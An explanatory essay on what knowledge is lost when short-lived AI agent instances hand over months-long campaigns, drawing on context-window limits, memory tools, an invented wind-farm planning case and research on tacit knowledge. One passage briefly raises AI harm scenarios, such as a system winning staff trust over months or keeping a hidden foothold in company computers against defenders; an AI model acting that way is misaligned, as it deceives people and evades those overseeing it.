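# What is lost when short-lived AI agents hand over a long campaign

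## Long campaigns and short-lived AI instances

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by sending messages, running programs, searching the web or editing files. Companies now give such agents work that takes weeks. Many human projects take longer, including campaigns. A campaign is a months-long effort towards one goal, in which other people react by pushing back, bargaining or changing their minds. Examples include lawsuits, elections and bids for building permission.

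No current AI model is known to work through a campaign in one unbroken stretch. The unit of work is the instance, a single run of the model that starts without memory of earlier runs and ends when its session closes or someone clears its context. Engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in a November 2025 post quoted by VentureBeat that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". Models have improved a great deal since then, but this is still true.

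The word "agent" tends to hide this, because a user may see one assistant that seems to be there all the time. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) explains that such an agent spends most of its time asleep. An event such as a timer or a message from another program wakes it. It does a stretch of work, saves some information about what happened, and goes back to sleep. The stored information lasts from one stretch to the next, as does the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, files and memory. The user's single assistant is a series of instances that work from the same stored information.

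### The context window

An instance starts with the general knowledge its model gained in training. All its other information is in its context window, the limited amount of text the model can take into account at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares this window to a working memory. It holds the standing instructions, the user's messages, the documents the instance opens, the results its tools return and the model's own output, including the reasoning it writes before answering, so it fills as the work goes on.

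Developers measure context windows in tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable generally available model for technical work, has a window of one million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 for that model, of which at most 922,000 can be input, and Google's *Long context* lists a million or more for many Gemini models. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages of text, so a million tokens is about 2,500 pages.

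Accuracy and recall get worse as the number of tokens grows, an effect that Anthropic and others call context rot, so a model with 2,500 pages in its window does not handle all of them equally well. If the input alone is larger than the window, Anthropic's system rejects the request. If a recent model reaches the limit while it is writing, it stops there. Some chat products drop the oldest messages first so that the conversation can continue, but the model then loses the beginning of it.

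### How long a session lasts

A session can end because its context window is full, but more often the task is finished, the user goes home, or a program crashes.

Published figures on how long AI agents work vary widely. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that in the company's own tests, the model can run loosely specified engineering work for days while directing hundreds or even more than a thousand subagents (further instances that each take on part of the job). Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed how long the company's programming agent, Claude Code, works in ordinary use before it stops. The median stretch lasted about 45 seconds. At the 99.9th percentile, the duration grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. These numbers are a rough lower bound, because a session can contain many such stretches and stronger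 models have come out since. Even a run of several days, though, is dozens of times shorter than an eight-month campaign.

A task can also take weeks because it involves long waits. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Kiran Prakash, 2026) describes an agent that orders parts for a manufacturer. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and then waits three weeks for the goods. The agent works only briefly between these waits, during which the supplier may raise the price, ask a question or stop replying. A campaign follows the same pattern on a larger scale, so even an instance with an unlimited context window would spend most of its time waiting for people to reply.

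### What passes to the next instance

A handoff passes unfinished work from one instance or person, the predecessor, to the next, the successor. Ordinary use of a model does not change its trained weights, so the successor does not inherit the predecessor's experience unless something carries it over. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 218 papers on this problem by where the memory is stored. It can be stored inside the model, in its trained weights or in the temporary numerical state it builds up while processing text, or outside the model, in written records and searchable stores. Most of the tools that developers document for everyday work store memory outside the model.

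The simplest of them is the handoff note, a short text in which the predecessor tells the successor what is done, what comes next and what to watch out for. A note can be part of a larger external memory, meaning files or databases outside the model that instances write to and read from. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, for example, a model can create, read, update and delete files in a directory that persists between sessions. An instance is meant to fetch only what it needs, when it needs it.

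A successor may therefore start with much less than its predecessors saved. Each new session of Anthropic's Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the saved notes, whichever comes first. That is about 4,000 words at most, less than one percent of a million-token window. An instance has to open the file to see the rest, and it will do so only if something prompts it to.

Compaction instead replaces a long context with a summary so that work can continue, usually in the same session. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a version in which the model itself writes the summary, which replaces the older part of the conversation. A developer can keep the latest exchanges word for word, rewrite the summary instructions if the standard ones drop something that a later step needs, and compact again when the conversation gets too long. OpenAI's counterpart packs "key prior state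 and reasoning" into an encrypted item that people cannot read, so a supervisor cannot directly check what was kept. In either version, the user may barely notice the change, but the model is in the same position as a newly arrived successor with regard to anything left out.

The alternative to choosing what to keep is to store a full record, the uncut log of what an instance saw and did. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that stores this log outside the context window, so an instance can pick up where it stopped reading or reread the events that led up to a particular moment. The engineers built it this way because summaries and deletions are irreversible decisions about what to keep, and it is hard to know in advance which details a later step will need. A stored log makes these decisions reversible, as long as the instance realises something is missing and the relevant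 part of the log fits into its window.

### Whether short runs add up

Short-lived AI instances have completed a long campaign in at least one field, mathematics. In 2026 Anthropic reported the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of Claude agents wrote in 11 days with only occasional high-level instructions from a researcher. The agents produced about six billion tokens of output, enough to fill a million-token context window 6,000 times, so no instance can have seen more than a small fraction of the project at once.

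The first attempts failed. After some early success, the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively, and their work supplied only about 7 percent of the substantive lines in the final proof. The project succeeded after it moved to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared graph of theorem statements and how they depend on one another. Agents used the graph to decide what to prove next, and a plain-language description of each theorem helped them find and reuse one another's results. Prove2Me also made the checking software run faster, so the shared memory cannot explain all of the improvement, though Anthropic considers the graph particularly helpful against memory degradation.

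Mathematics suits this kind of relay. A program called Lean checks every step, so a successor can rely on a predecessor's theorem without knowing how it was found. Theorems also don't react to what the agents do. Most long projects in ordinary life depend on people, who may take offence at a clumsy question or change tactics when an agent's last move succeeds. So do some scenarios of harm from AI, such as a system spending months gaining the trust of an organisation's staff, or keeping a foothold in a company's computers while the defenders search for it. Judging how realistic such a scenario is requires a view on whether a succession of short-lived instances could carry it through. A firm considering whether to give a year-long negotiation to AI agents faces the same question.

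One argument is that short-lived AI instances can sustain a long campaign, just as organisations outlive their staff. People resign and shifts change, but the work continues because there are files, routines and briefings. AI instances even have an advantage, since the successor is often the same model as the predecessor, with the same general abilities, and lacks only what the predecessor learned during the campaign. The opposing argument is that a months-long campaign needs one long-lived agent, because what an agent learns along the way is exactly what decides a contest or a negotiation, and much of it is never written down.

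Neither argument is conclusive until we know what this knowledge consists of, how much of it its holder could write down, and how much of that a newcomer could use. The answers may well differ between knowing a deadline and sensing when somebody is bluffing.

### A wind farm in 200 sessions

In an invented case, a company with four employees wants to put six wind turbines on a ridge. It needs planning consent, which is the local council's permission to build. A residents' group with money and a lawyer opposes the scheme. The company uses an AI system to prepare documents, answer letters and talk to the council. Everyone involved knows it is an AI, and a director approves whatever goes out. The effort takes eight months and about 200 sessions, a little more than one per working day.

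The planning officer handles the application and will write the recommendation on which the council's committee votes. Over the months the system learns that she likes a phone call before a formal document arrives, and that she answers short emails the same morning and leaves long ones until Friday. When she says that a change "might need another look", she means no. A different developer once sent her a revised drawing the day before a committee meeting, and she has distrusted late changes ever since. In the third month the system found an error in its own noise figures and told her before she had noticed it. Since then she has told it informally which of the bodies she consults is unhappy, though she has no duty to. The system now has both information about her and a relationship with her, made up of what has happened between them.

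The system studies the residents' lawyer as an opponent. He files on the last permitted day. His letters raise ten or twelve points, but he later pursues only two, usually ones that first appeared in an annex. Twice he has threatened to take the council to court, and both times he dropped the matter after the company offered a site visit. If the company concedes something small, he asks for something larger. By the fifth month he has also learned that the company answers every point at length, so he adds trivial points to draw out more text and then searches the answers for contradictions.

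The planning office also has habits that appear in no published guidance. A 21-day deadline runs from the day the clerk logs a letter. Nobody circulates papers in the week before a committee meeting. The ecologist expects to see an informal draft before the official survey, and takes it badly if there is none. Applicants always photograph the ridge from the lay-by next to the church, because earlier applicants did and the committee members like to compare the pictures.

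If an average session reads and writes 150,000 tokens, the full record of the campaign comes to 30 million tokens, or about 75,000 pages, many of them from the same documents opened repeatedly. The instance that starts session 200, on the morning of the committee meeting, can read at most about a thirtieth of that record, and it has never communicated with the officer or the lawyer.

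## Situational knowledge and the cost of being new

The instance that opens session 200 of the wind-farm campaign can draft a noise statement as well as the one that ran session 40, but it lacks situational knowledge, such as how the clerk counts 21 days or that the officer distrusts late changes. Such knowledge is useful in one setting, and general training does not supply it.

Situational knowledge, unlike general skill, stops being useful when its holder moves to another council, with another officer and another opponent. Practice in reading planning officers would still help there, but knowing that one officer means no when she says "might need another look" would not. Many abilities combine the two. A barrister who has appeared before the same judge for ten years has become better both at advocacy and at dealing with that judge, and only a change of court would show how much of each.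 Some situational knowledge is easy to put into words, such as the clerk's rule about deadlines, which fits on one line.

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic account of situational knowledge in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), an essay against central economic planning. He thought a committee of experts might be able to gather scientific knowledge, but not knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place." His examples were a shipper who makes a living by filling half-empty tramp steamers, an estate agent who hears of temporary opportunities, and a dealer who profits from price differences between places.

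Hayek argued that a planning authority could not gather all this, because the knowledge would have to reach it as statistics, which lump together things that differ in location, quality and other particulars. Decisions often depend on those particulars, so he wanted the person on the spot to decide, with prices conveying what that person needed to know about the rest of the economy. His remedy relies on a decision-maker who already has the local knowledge, whereas in a relay of AI instances a new one arrives every morning and has to be given it. His argument does not prove that this must fail, because a successor takes over the same situation as its predecessor and can read the original letters instead of averages.

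Economists later called a related idea firm-specific human capital. Human capital is the skill and knowledge that make a person productive. In the 1960s Gary Becker distinguished general training, which makes a worker more productive at many firms, from specific training, which does so mainly at the firm that provides it. He counted familiarising new employees with an organisation as specific training. When an experienced employee leaves, the employer loses that investment and the employee can't sell the knowledge to another firm.

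People who test AI systems need the same distinction. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a paper from the evaluation organisation METR, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) use "context" to mean information that experienced employees rely on but that the task description omits and most outside experts lack. Their example is a programmer who maintains a piece of software. She guesses the cause of a new fault from past faults, knows where in the code to look, and knows whether her organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair.

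### Surgeons with two hospitals, analysts with a new bank

Skill and familiarity with a workplace usually grow together, so their effects are hard to separate. To address this, Huckman and Pisano (2006), in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, compared each surgeon's performance at different hospitals. Many heart surgeons in Pennsylvania were freelancers who operated at two or more hospitals in the same months, while the nurses and technicians each worked for one hospital. A surgeon therefore brought the same skill to a team she worked with every week and to one she worked with only occasionally.

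Huckman and Pisano (2003) used records of more than 38,000 bypass operations by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals in 1994 and 1995 in *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance*, an earlier version of the article. In a bypass, the surgeon grafts on a piece of vein or artery to carry blood around a blockage near the heart. About 30 percent of the surgeons worked at more than one hospital in an average quarter. Huckman and Pisano modelled each patient's risk of dying in hospital, allowing for the patient's condition and the past results of the surgeon and the hospital. They then added the number of bypasses the surgeon had done at that hospital in the previous quarter and, separately, the number done elsewhere in that quarter.

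A surgeon's patients were less likely to die at a hospital where she had done more operations. About 18 more operations there corresponded to a risk of death 0.33 percentage points lower, nearly a fifth of the typical 1.8 percent. Ten more operations at other hospitals corresponded to a drop of 0.01 points, too small to distinguish from no effect. Huckman and Pisano estimated that Pennsylvania would have had about 12 fewer deaths a year, out of roughly 600, if every surgeon who split her time between hospitals had moved all her patients to her main one.

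Besides familiarity, influence could explain the benefit of local practice, since a surgeon who brings a hospital a lot of business may get its best nurses. Huckman and Pisano used each surgeon's share of a hospital's bypasses as a rough measure of influence. When they controlled for this, the benefit of local practice shrank by about a fifth but remained clear, although the difference between the effects of local and outside practice was no longer statistically significant. Their data also cannot show whether a surgeon learned to work with a team or suited it from the first day.

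Reverse causation is a more serious problem. Doctors may send a surgeon more patients at the hospital where she already does well, and counting only the previous quarter's operations reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Ramanarayanan (2006), in *Does Practice make Perfect?*, studied extra operations that had nothing to do with a surgeon's quality, such as those she took over when a colleague retired. In Florida's records for 1994 to 2003, each extra operation lowered mortality by 0.03 percentage points, a relative drop of nearly 1 percent, and the effect was equally strong at every hospital where the surgeon worked. This evidence suggests that practice makes surgeons better and that they carry the whole improvement from one hospital to another.

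Ramanarayanan's method deals with reverse causation better, so the case for a large local component in surgery is shaky. Bypass surgery may also be a poor place to look for one, because the procedure is much the same everywhere and the patient is under anesthesia.

Financial analysts study companies and advise investors on their shares. *Can They Take It With Them?*, by Boris Groysberg, Linda-Eling Lee and Ashish Nanda (2008), followed star analysts who changed employers. An earlier version by Groysberg and Nanda used investment banks' records for 1988 to 1996. According to IESE Business School, a companion study of the same years identified stars through the rankings in *Institutional Investor* magazine and covered 3,408 ranked and 6,123 unranked analysts at 24 leading American banks.

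The stars' performance dropped as soon as they changed firms, and it stayed lower for at least five years. The drop was largest for those who went to weaker firms or moved alone. Stars who moved between equally capable firms took two years to recover, while those who brought team members along or joined a stronger firm showed no significant decline.

The moves between equal firms are the most informative, because a difference in resources can't easily explain the drop. Analysts of proven ability did the same job at a comparable bank and performed worse for two years. The results for teams suggest that analysts who moved alone did worse partly because they had lost particular colleagues. An analyst who changes firms still remembers her old surroundings but no longer has them, whereas a successor AI instance has the same files, tools and planning officer as its predecessor but no memory of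 them.

However, analysts did not move at random. Groysberg and Nanda, in a study of analysts who founded their own firms, found that stars are less likely than other analysts to move to another employer, so the stars who do move are an unusual group. Some may leave because they have fallen out with colleagues or sense that their best years are over, and their results might have slipped even if they had stayed. A bank that hires a whole team has probably also picked a star it expects to do well. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When ‘Stars’ Migrate, Do They Still Perform Like Stars?* draws on research into American football players to argue that stars can repeat their earlier performance elsewhere in some jobs but not in others.

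### How long it takes to learn a project

Software projects keep dated records of every change, so researchers can track how newcomers learn month by month, as Minghui Zhou and Audris Mockus did in "Developer Fluency" (2010). In three small and medium-sized projects, the number of tasks a developer completed per month rose with time on the project and levelled off within a few months. In a large project, it took up to a year to level off.

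A count of tasks gives a one-line correction the same weight as a redesign. When Zhou and Mockus adjusted for difficulty, productivity kept rising over the three years they measured, without levelling off. Developers also moved steadily towards work that mattered more to customers, the whole system, the rest of the team and the project's future. If planning campaigns resemble large software projects, a person who joined the wind-farm company in month one would still be improving when the committee voted in month eight.

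Some of that improvement is general skill that a developer could take elsewhere, because developers gain programming experience as they work on the project. People who stay for three years are also probably not typical of those who join. Managers also decide who does what. Green and Jaspan, who study how developers become productive, point out that people early in their careers know less about the tools, infrastructure and processes than their senior colleagues, and typically get different tasks. A developer who moves on to more important work may have gained her manager's trust as much as knowledge.

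### Insiders and outsiders on the same job

A more direct method is to time an insider and a skilled outsider on the same job. Kwa and colleagues did this on a small scale with METR's own software. They took recent issues (reported faults or requested changes) from an internal code repository and recorded how long its maintainers, the staff who look after the code, took to resolve them. Outside contractors, drawn from a pool of skilled professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average, then attempted the same work. Maintainers graded the results from 0 to 1, where 1 meant that the change could be accepted without changes. Four of the jobs have times for both groups.

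| Job | Maintainer | Contractor | Extra time | Contractor's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a missing-file error | 5 min | 81 min | 76 min | 1 |
| Correct the weighting in a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min | 93 min | 0.25 |
| One part of a two-part issue (contractor had a slight variant) | 5 min | 69 min | 64 min | 1 |
| Write simple comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 88 min | 0.75 |

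Kwa and colleagues put the outsider's slowdown at 5 to 18 times. The extra time varies much less than that ratio, from 64 to 93 minutes. This looks more like an initial delay than a slower pace of work. The outsider seems to need an hour or more to learn where things are and how they fit together before doing the job.

Four jobs, three of which took an insider five minutes, cannot establish that, but another check by Kwa and colleagues also suggests it. They gave contractors six tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard test built from real issues in public software projects. Its time estimates assume an engineer who has already spent a few hours getting to know the code. Four tasks estimated at under 15 minutes took the contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two tasks estimated at one to four hours took between two and three hours, as expected. A fixed amount of time spent learning the code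 would produce this pattern, because an extra hour lengthens a short job by a much larger proportion than a long one.

Someone who stays on a project has to get oriented only once, but in a relay each successor may have to do it again. If 200 different people each did one session of the wind-farm work and needed 75 minutes to find their way in, they would spend 250 hours getting oriented. An AI instance reads far faster than a person, so it would need much less time. But METR's contractors could take the time they needed, and the code didn't change while they looked around. A successor that has to take a call from the planning officer as soon as it starts can't spend an hour finding out who she is first.

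Outsiders also had more trouble recognising good work. When maintainers graded the same solutions, their grades correlated at 88 to 91 percent, while contractors' grades correlated at only 50 to 60 percent. A successor often has to make this kind of judgement, for instance when deciding whether a half-finished draft is right for this committee.

Kwa and colleagues gave the same repository's issues to three AI models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The models did worse than the maintainers' times would predict, but about as well as the contractors' times would. In some 30 attempts, none of them managed the simple comments that took a maintainer five minutes. The contractors often didn't know the tools, while the models knew the tools but struggled with the wider context of a real codebase. These models date from 2024 and today's are far stronger, so their failures are out of date, but the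 gap between maintainers and contractors still applies since it was measured in people.

### What a time horizon measures

The comparison affects how to read METR's time horizons, a widely used measure of AI progress. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR estimates it by fitting this curve to a model's successes and failures:

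p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time skilled people need for the task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability and zero into one half, so p is 50 percent when t equals h. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) stresses that the horizon is not the time an agent can work unattended. A model might take twenty minutes to finish a task that takes skilled people ten hours, or work for days without finishing it.

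The value of t normally comes from people who know the field but not the project. This makes little difference for most of METR's tasks, because the designers chose work that needs little context. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a re-analysis of METR's data on 228 tasks, found that human time is a good overall guide to how hard such work is for models, although the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes.

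The figure is hard to apply to jobs where insiders have a large advantage. Suppose a model has a horizon of 16 hours. If insiders are 5 to 18 times faster than outsiders at every length of task, the model can do half of the jobs that take an insider between 53 minutes and about three hours. If outsiders instead need an extra 75 minutes whatever the task's length, the equivalent is almost 15 hours of an insider's time. METR's few paired timings fit the fixed delay better, but they come from small programming jobs, and a newcomer to a campaign may have far more to learn.

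METR's original set of tasks also left out much of what makes a campaign difficult. No task involved working with or against other agents, few penalized a single mistake, and the environment rarely changed unless the model changed it. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 such "messiness" factors and found that each additional factor lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points, after allowing for task length. Models improved at similar rates on the messier and tidier tasks, so the lower success on messy tasks isn't evidence of a ceiling on progress.

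Kwa and colleagues also give a reason to expect being new to become less of a disadvantage. They chose a horizon of one working month (167 hours) as a milestone partly because new employees start to be useful after about a month. A model that could do a month's work might learn its surroundings as an employee does, then take on jobs that need a lot of context. In a campaign, this would help most if the model kept what it had learned.

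### What newcomers do not know

Timings show how much time is lost to being new, but reveal little about what newcomers lack. Research on onboarding, the process by which recruits become working members of an organisation, addresses this directly. Talya Bauer and colleagues (2007) pooled the results of earlier studies in a meta-analysis covering 70 samples of newcomers. In their model, newcomers adjust by learning what others expect of them, gaining confidence that they can do the work, and winning their colleagues' acceptance. Both the way the organisation introduces people and newcomers' own efforts to find things out contribute to all three. Newcomers who adjust well tend to perform better, to be more satisfied and to stay longer.

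The results broadly supported the model, but they are correlations, and people who do well from the start may come to feel confident and accepted because of it. The meta-analysis also doesn't compare newcomers with equally able veterans, so it can't estimate the disadvantage of being new, as the surgeon and contractor studies attempt to. It is useful here because it separates things a briefing can supply from things it can't. A successor instance can read what the director expects of it, but acceptance has to come from other people.

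*Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) lists what an engineer with years at a software company knows that a skilled newcomer doesn't: the reasons behind old design decisions, how to release software on the company's own systems, which compliance rules apply, what worked in past emergencies, and the conventions of particular teams. Bakal argues that AI agents also lack this knowledge and learn it as awkwardly as newcomers do. An agent guesses at a convention, a colleague corrects it, and the agent runs into the next rule it didn't know about. The failed attempts and corrections fill the agent's context window and take up senior engineers' time, which METR's timings of contractors leave out.

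Yahoo, where Bakal works, packaged some of this knowledge into 87 sets of instructions for AI agents. In an anonymous survey, 67 engineers reported saving an average of 2.6 hours a week. The engineers estimated the savings themselves, so the figure is a weak measure of the knowledge's value, and it does not measure how much the agents' work improved.

A human newcomer usually knows that she is new, and asks questions. Kwa and colleagues found that the models they tested tended to act as if they already had the information they needed for a task, and looked for more only after something had gone wrong. In one task, the instructions pointed the model to a file on the same computer that explained how to use a program interface. The models typically guessed the commands first and opened the file only when they got an error. Newer models may be more careful, but wrong guesses are harder to notice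 in a campaign. If an instance wrongly guesses that it should send the planning officer three pages on a Tuesday, it gets no error message, and the officer's reply arrives on Friday, after the instance's session has ended.

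## Tacit knowledge: unsaid, unsayable or not yet understood

Before the committee meeting, the instance in session 199 writes a handoff note for its successor and leaves out much of what it knows. It has learned that the clerk counts the 21 days from the day of logging, but doesn't mention this because it seems obvious. It can tell from the planning officer's manner on the phone when she is open to persuasion, but whenever it tries to describe the difference, it writes a platitude. It tells the successor to ring her before sending anything formal because that has always gone well, but it has no idea why. Perhaps she uses the calls to raise objections that she would rather not put in writing. If so, a successor that sends a friendly email instead won't hear those objections.

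All of this is tacit knowledge, which its holder uses but has not put into words. It includes things nobody bothered to write down, things that are hard to express and things the holder has not worked out, and each needs a different remedy. A checklist or a well-aimed question would bring out the clerk's rule. A successor might learn to recognize the officer's tone from recordings or practice. Somebody would have to investigate why the calls help, because writing a more careful handoff note would not reveal the reason.

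### Knowing more than one can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, introduced the idea of tacit knowledge in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). He summed it up in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "we can know more than we can tell." For instance, people can recognise a friend's face among thousands but can't say how.

Polanyi explained this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. Kimble's *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge* illustrates them with Polanyi's example of a carpenter driving in a nail. The carpenter concentrates on the nail and has only a subsidiary awareness of the hammer, as something that guides his hand. Much of a skill consists of things in this background, so to explain it, a skilled person must describe things he normally pays no attention to.

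Polanyi also thought that no text, map or formula means anything without a reader who brings tacit knowledge to it. He imagined a traveller who writes to a friend about a journey. The traveller draws on his own experience to make sense of the journey and put it into words, and the friend draws on hers to interpret them. When the writer and the reader of a handoff note are the same model, they share nearly everything except what the writer saw during its session, which is unfortunately what the note is meant to convey.

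If all knowledge has a tacit side, people can't use Polanyi's argument to decide which parts of their knowledge to try to write down. Harry Collins, a sociologist who studies how scientists learn from one another, gives a more helpful account in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), where he classifies tacit knowledge by what prevents people from making it explicit.

Relational tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason", Collins writes in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviews of the book. Someone may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what the other person needs to hear. Collins calls the second case mismatched saliences, and the clerk's 21 days are an example. People can put relational tacit knowledge into words, at least a bit at a time.

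Somatic tacit knowledge, such as how to balance on a bicycle, depends on the body. Scientists can in principle explain how a rider balances, but a rider's reflexes are too slow for them to apply the explanation and stay upright. Collins suggests that a rider could apply it on the Moon, where a bicycle would topple more slowly.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals draw on it by living in that society. A martial artist could win a bout by hitting his opponent over the head with a baseball bat, but everyone involved would know that this was improper. No rulebook lists every improper move, and new cases keep coming up. Collins thinks nobody can yet foresee how to make such knowledge explicit, although he doesn't rule out that a future science of social life could do it.

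These kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together, and Collins points out that they feel the same to a person who lacks them. A failed handoff therefore doesn't show which kind was missing. The successor can tell only that it followed the instructions and got a bad result.

Collins's classification is also about what people could explain in principle, whereas a handoff depends on what one predecessor can explain before its session ends. A baker may have a habit that a physicist could describe after a week of measurements, but if the baker has never noticed it, he can't pass it on in a letter.

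### The baker and the bread machine

The Japanese management scholars Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi were more hopeful about turning tacit knowledge into text. In *The Knowledge-Creating Company* (1995) they described a four-step cycle. An apprentice picks up tacit knowledge by working with an expert (socialisation), then puts it into words (externalisation). The organisation combines it with other written knowledge (combination), and people practise the result until it becomes second nature (internalisation). The cycle then repeats with more people.

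Their best-known example is a home bread machine. In 1985 engineers at Matsushita, now Panasonic, could not get a prototype to knead dough properly. Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer, apprenticed herself to the head baker of an Osaka hotel and eventually noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it. After a year of experiments, she and the engineers reproduced this effect, partly by adding ribs to the inside of the dough case.

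Kimble argues that this account departs from Polanyi, who saw the tacit and the explicit as two sides of all knowledge. Nonaka treats them as two separate kinds, which makes converting one into the other look simple. In 2009 Nonaka and a co-author instead described a continuum between the two, but Kimble still considers this fundamentally different from Polanyi's view.

The bread machine shows why "conversion" is a misleading word. The baker never put his skill into words. Tanaka found a description of one part of it, and the engineers then built a mechanism that works differently from a pair of hands. Collins, who has also analysed the work of a master baker, agrees that machines can take over much of this work, but he thinks they cannot judge how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable, because that depends on the people who eat it.

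This is fairly good news for handoffs. A partial description can be enough, because a successor has to match its predecessor's results and need not reproduce all of its knowledge. But the Matsushita team was free to ruin dough while it worked out the rest, whereas a planning officer would not put up with a year of experiments.

### Too costly to write down, or impossible?

Economists have argued about how much of tacit knowledge can't be put into words. Cowan, David and Foray (2000) complain in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* that other economists treat any knowledge without a visible document as tacit, and that the term now "obscures more than it clarifies."

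According to Kimble, they begin by separating knowledge that somebody has articulated, knowledge that somebody could articulate but hasn't, and knowledge that nobody could articulate. They set the last aside as "not very interesting" and concentrate on knowledge that people could articulate. Their main concept is the codebook, a shared set of terms and standards that people need in order to read a message.

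Sometimes a codebook exists but people rarely open it. A group of researchers may seem to work by unspoken intuition because they all learned the same textbook years ago and know it by heart. They go back to it only when they disagree or forget something, so a visitor doesn't see the book and concludes that their knowledge is tacit. Cowan and colleagues think many studies of tacit knowledge made this mistake.

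Other groups have no codebook because nobody has needed one. People who agree about what to do have little reason to write rules until a dispute arises. The decision to write something down then depends on whether the benefits justify the work. A group may first have to develop the concepts and vocabulary, then write the codebook and keep it consistent as things change. Kimble adds that the upkeep can become too much work for knowledge rooted in relationships, where meanings keep shifting.

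If this view is right, AI instances should have far less tacit knowledge than people do, because writing takes them so little effort. A busy planning consultant won't write two pages about a phone call, but an AI instance can do it in a minute. Much of the work then shifts to the reader. If each of the first 199 sessions left 2,000 words of observations, the instance in session 200 would have about 400,000 words to read, more than half of a million-token context window. Some of those observations would be outdated, such as notes on tactics that the residents' lawyer gave up months ago.

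Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002), in *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?*, replied that the skeptics had blurred the difference between knowing facts and having a skill. They also thought that people can rarely codify a whole body of knowledge without changing it, since most useful knowledge mixes parts that people can write down with parts that they can't. Finally, they objected to the assumption that codification is always progress.

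In a chapter of *The Learning Economy and the Economics of Hope*, Bengt-Åke Lundvall writes that an outstanding cook or violinist can write a book about how to do what she does, but an amateur who follows it will do it less well. He still accepts a distinction, which he credits to Cowan and colleagues, between knowledge that is tacit because people lack incentives to write it down and knowledge that is tacit by nature. Both sides therefore agree that both kinds exist, but they disagree about how much knowledge belongs to each and whether knowledge that is tacit by nature is important enough to study.

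The objection about progress has some force in a campaign, because some knowledge stays unsaid for good reasons and better note-taking would not be an improvement there. A note of what the planning officer said in confidence about the bodies she consults would help the next instance, but if it came out, it could embarrass her and stop her confiding. A written profile of the lawyer's habits would be as useful to the lawyer as to the next instance.

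The point about skill matters less for successive AI instances than for a violinist and her readers, because most of an instance's skill comes from its model's training, so its successor already has it. The dispute applies only to the skill an instance picks up during the campaign, such as its ability to interpret the officer's tone.

Cowan and colleagues also tend to assume that whoever holds the knowledge could state it if someone made it worthwhile. Two cases from the history of technology cast doubt on that assumption.

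### A laser that wouldn't lase

In the early 1970s Collins studied how scientists learned to build the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser from a laboratory in Quebec. He recalls in Physics Today's *Q&A* that everyone who relied on written articles built something that looked like a laser but produced no beam.

The trouble was the lead connecting a large capacitor, a device that stores electric charge, to an electrode at the top of the laser. If the lead was too long, its inductance (its opposition to a rapid change in current) was too high for the laser to work. A circuit diagram shows that two parts are connected but not how far apart they are. People with only a diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench and ran a long lead up to the electrode. Those who had visited a working laboratory had seen the awkward metal frame that held the capacitor near the top, so they built one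 too.

The instruction "Keep this lead short" is only four words long, so Cowan and colleagues could fairly claim the laser as an example of knowledge that somebody had failed to write down. Collins now counts much of what the builders knew as relational. But nobody could write that instruction without knowing that the lead's length mattered, and Collins says people didn't understand this. A visitor could copy the frame without knowing what it was for and still get a working laser. Copying a complete example can therefore pass on something that neither the teacher nor the pupil understands.

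This is a case study, and laboratories that exchanged visitors may have been better in other ways. But the lead is a specific physical explanation for the failures, so explaining them does not require a general difference in skill.

Collins (2001) described a similar problem with measurements on sapphire. A group in Moscow had been making them for 20 years, but Western laboratories struggled to reproduce them, and some scientists began to doubt the Russian results. Trust returned after Russians and Westerners made the measurements together. Collins attributed at least some of the delay to tacit knowledge. The case also shows that a successor who can't get a correct instruction to work may conclude that its predecessor was mistaken and discard the instruction.

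### A material nobody could remake

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a US nuclear warhead. The United States made it in the 1980s and later closed the plant. When the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's warheads, needed more to refurbish the W76, it could not at first reproduce the material. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported that the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008 and that NNSA spent $69 million on the production problems.

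GAO, quoted in Fox News' *Nuclear warhead upgrade delayed government labs forgot how to make parts*, blamed poor records and the departure of almost all the staff who knew how to make the material. In answers published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, NNSA acknowledged the retirements but described the difficulties as normal for a new production line. By then NNSA had solved them, and it considered the new material at least as good as the old.

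Better records would have preserved what Fogbank's makers knew but left unsaid, though not everything the material depended on. Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of the US weapons laboratories, later reported that the original material had depended on an impurity, and that its makers had not known this. Even a handbook containing everything they thought important would have left out the impurity, and so would interviews with the retired staff.

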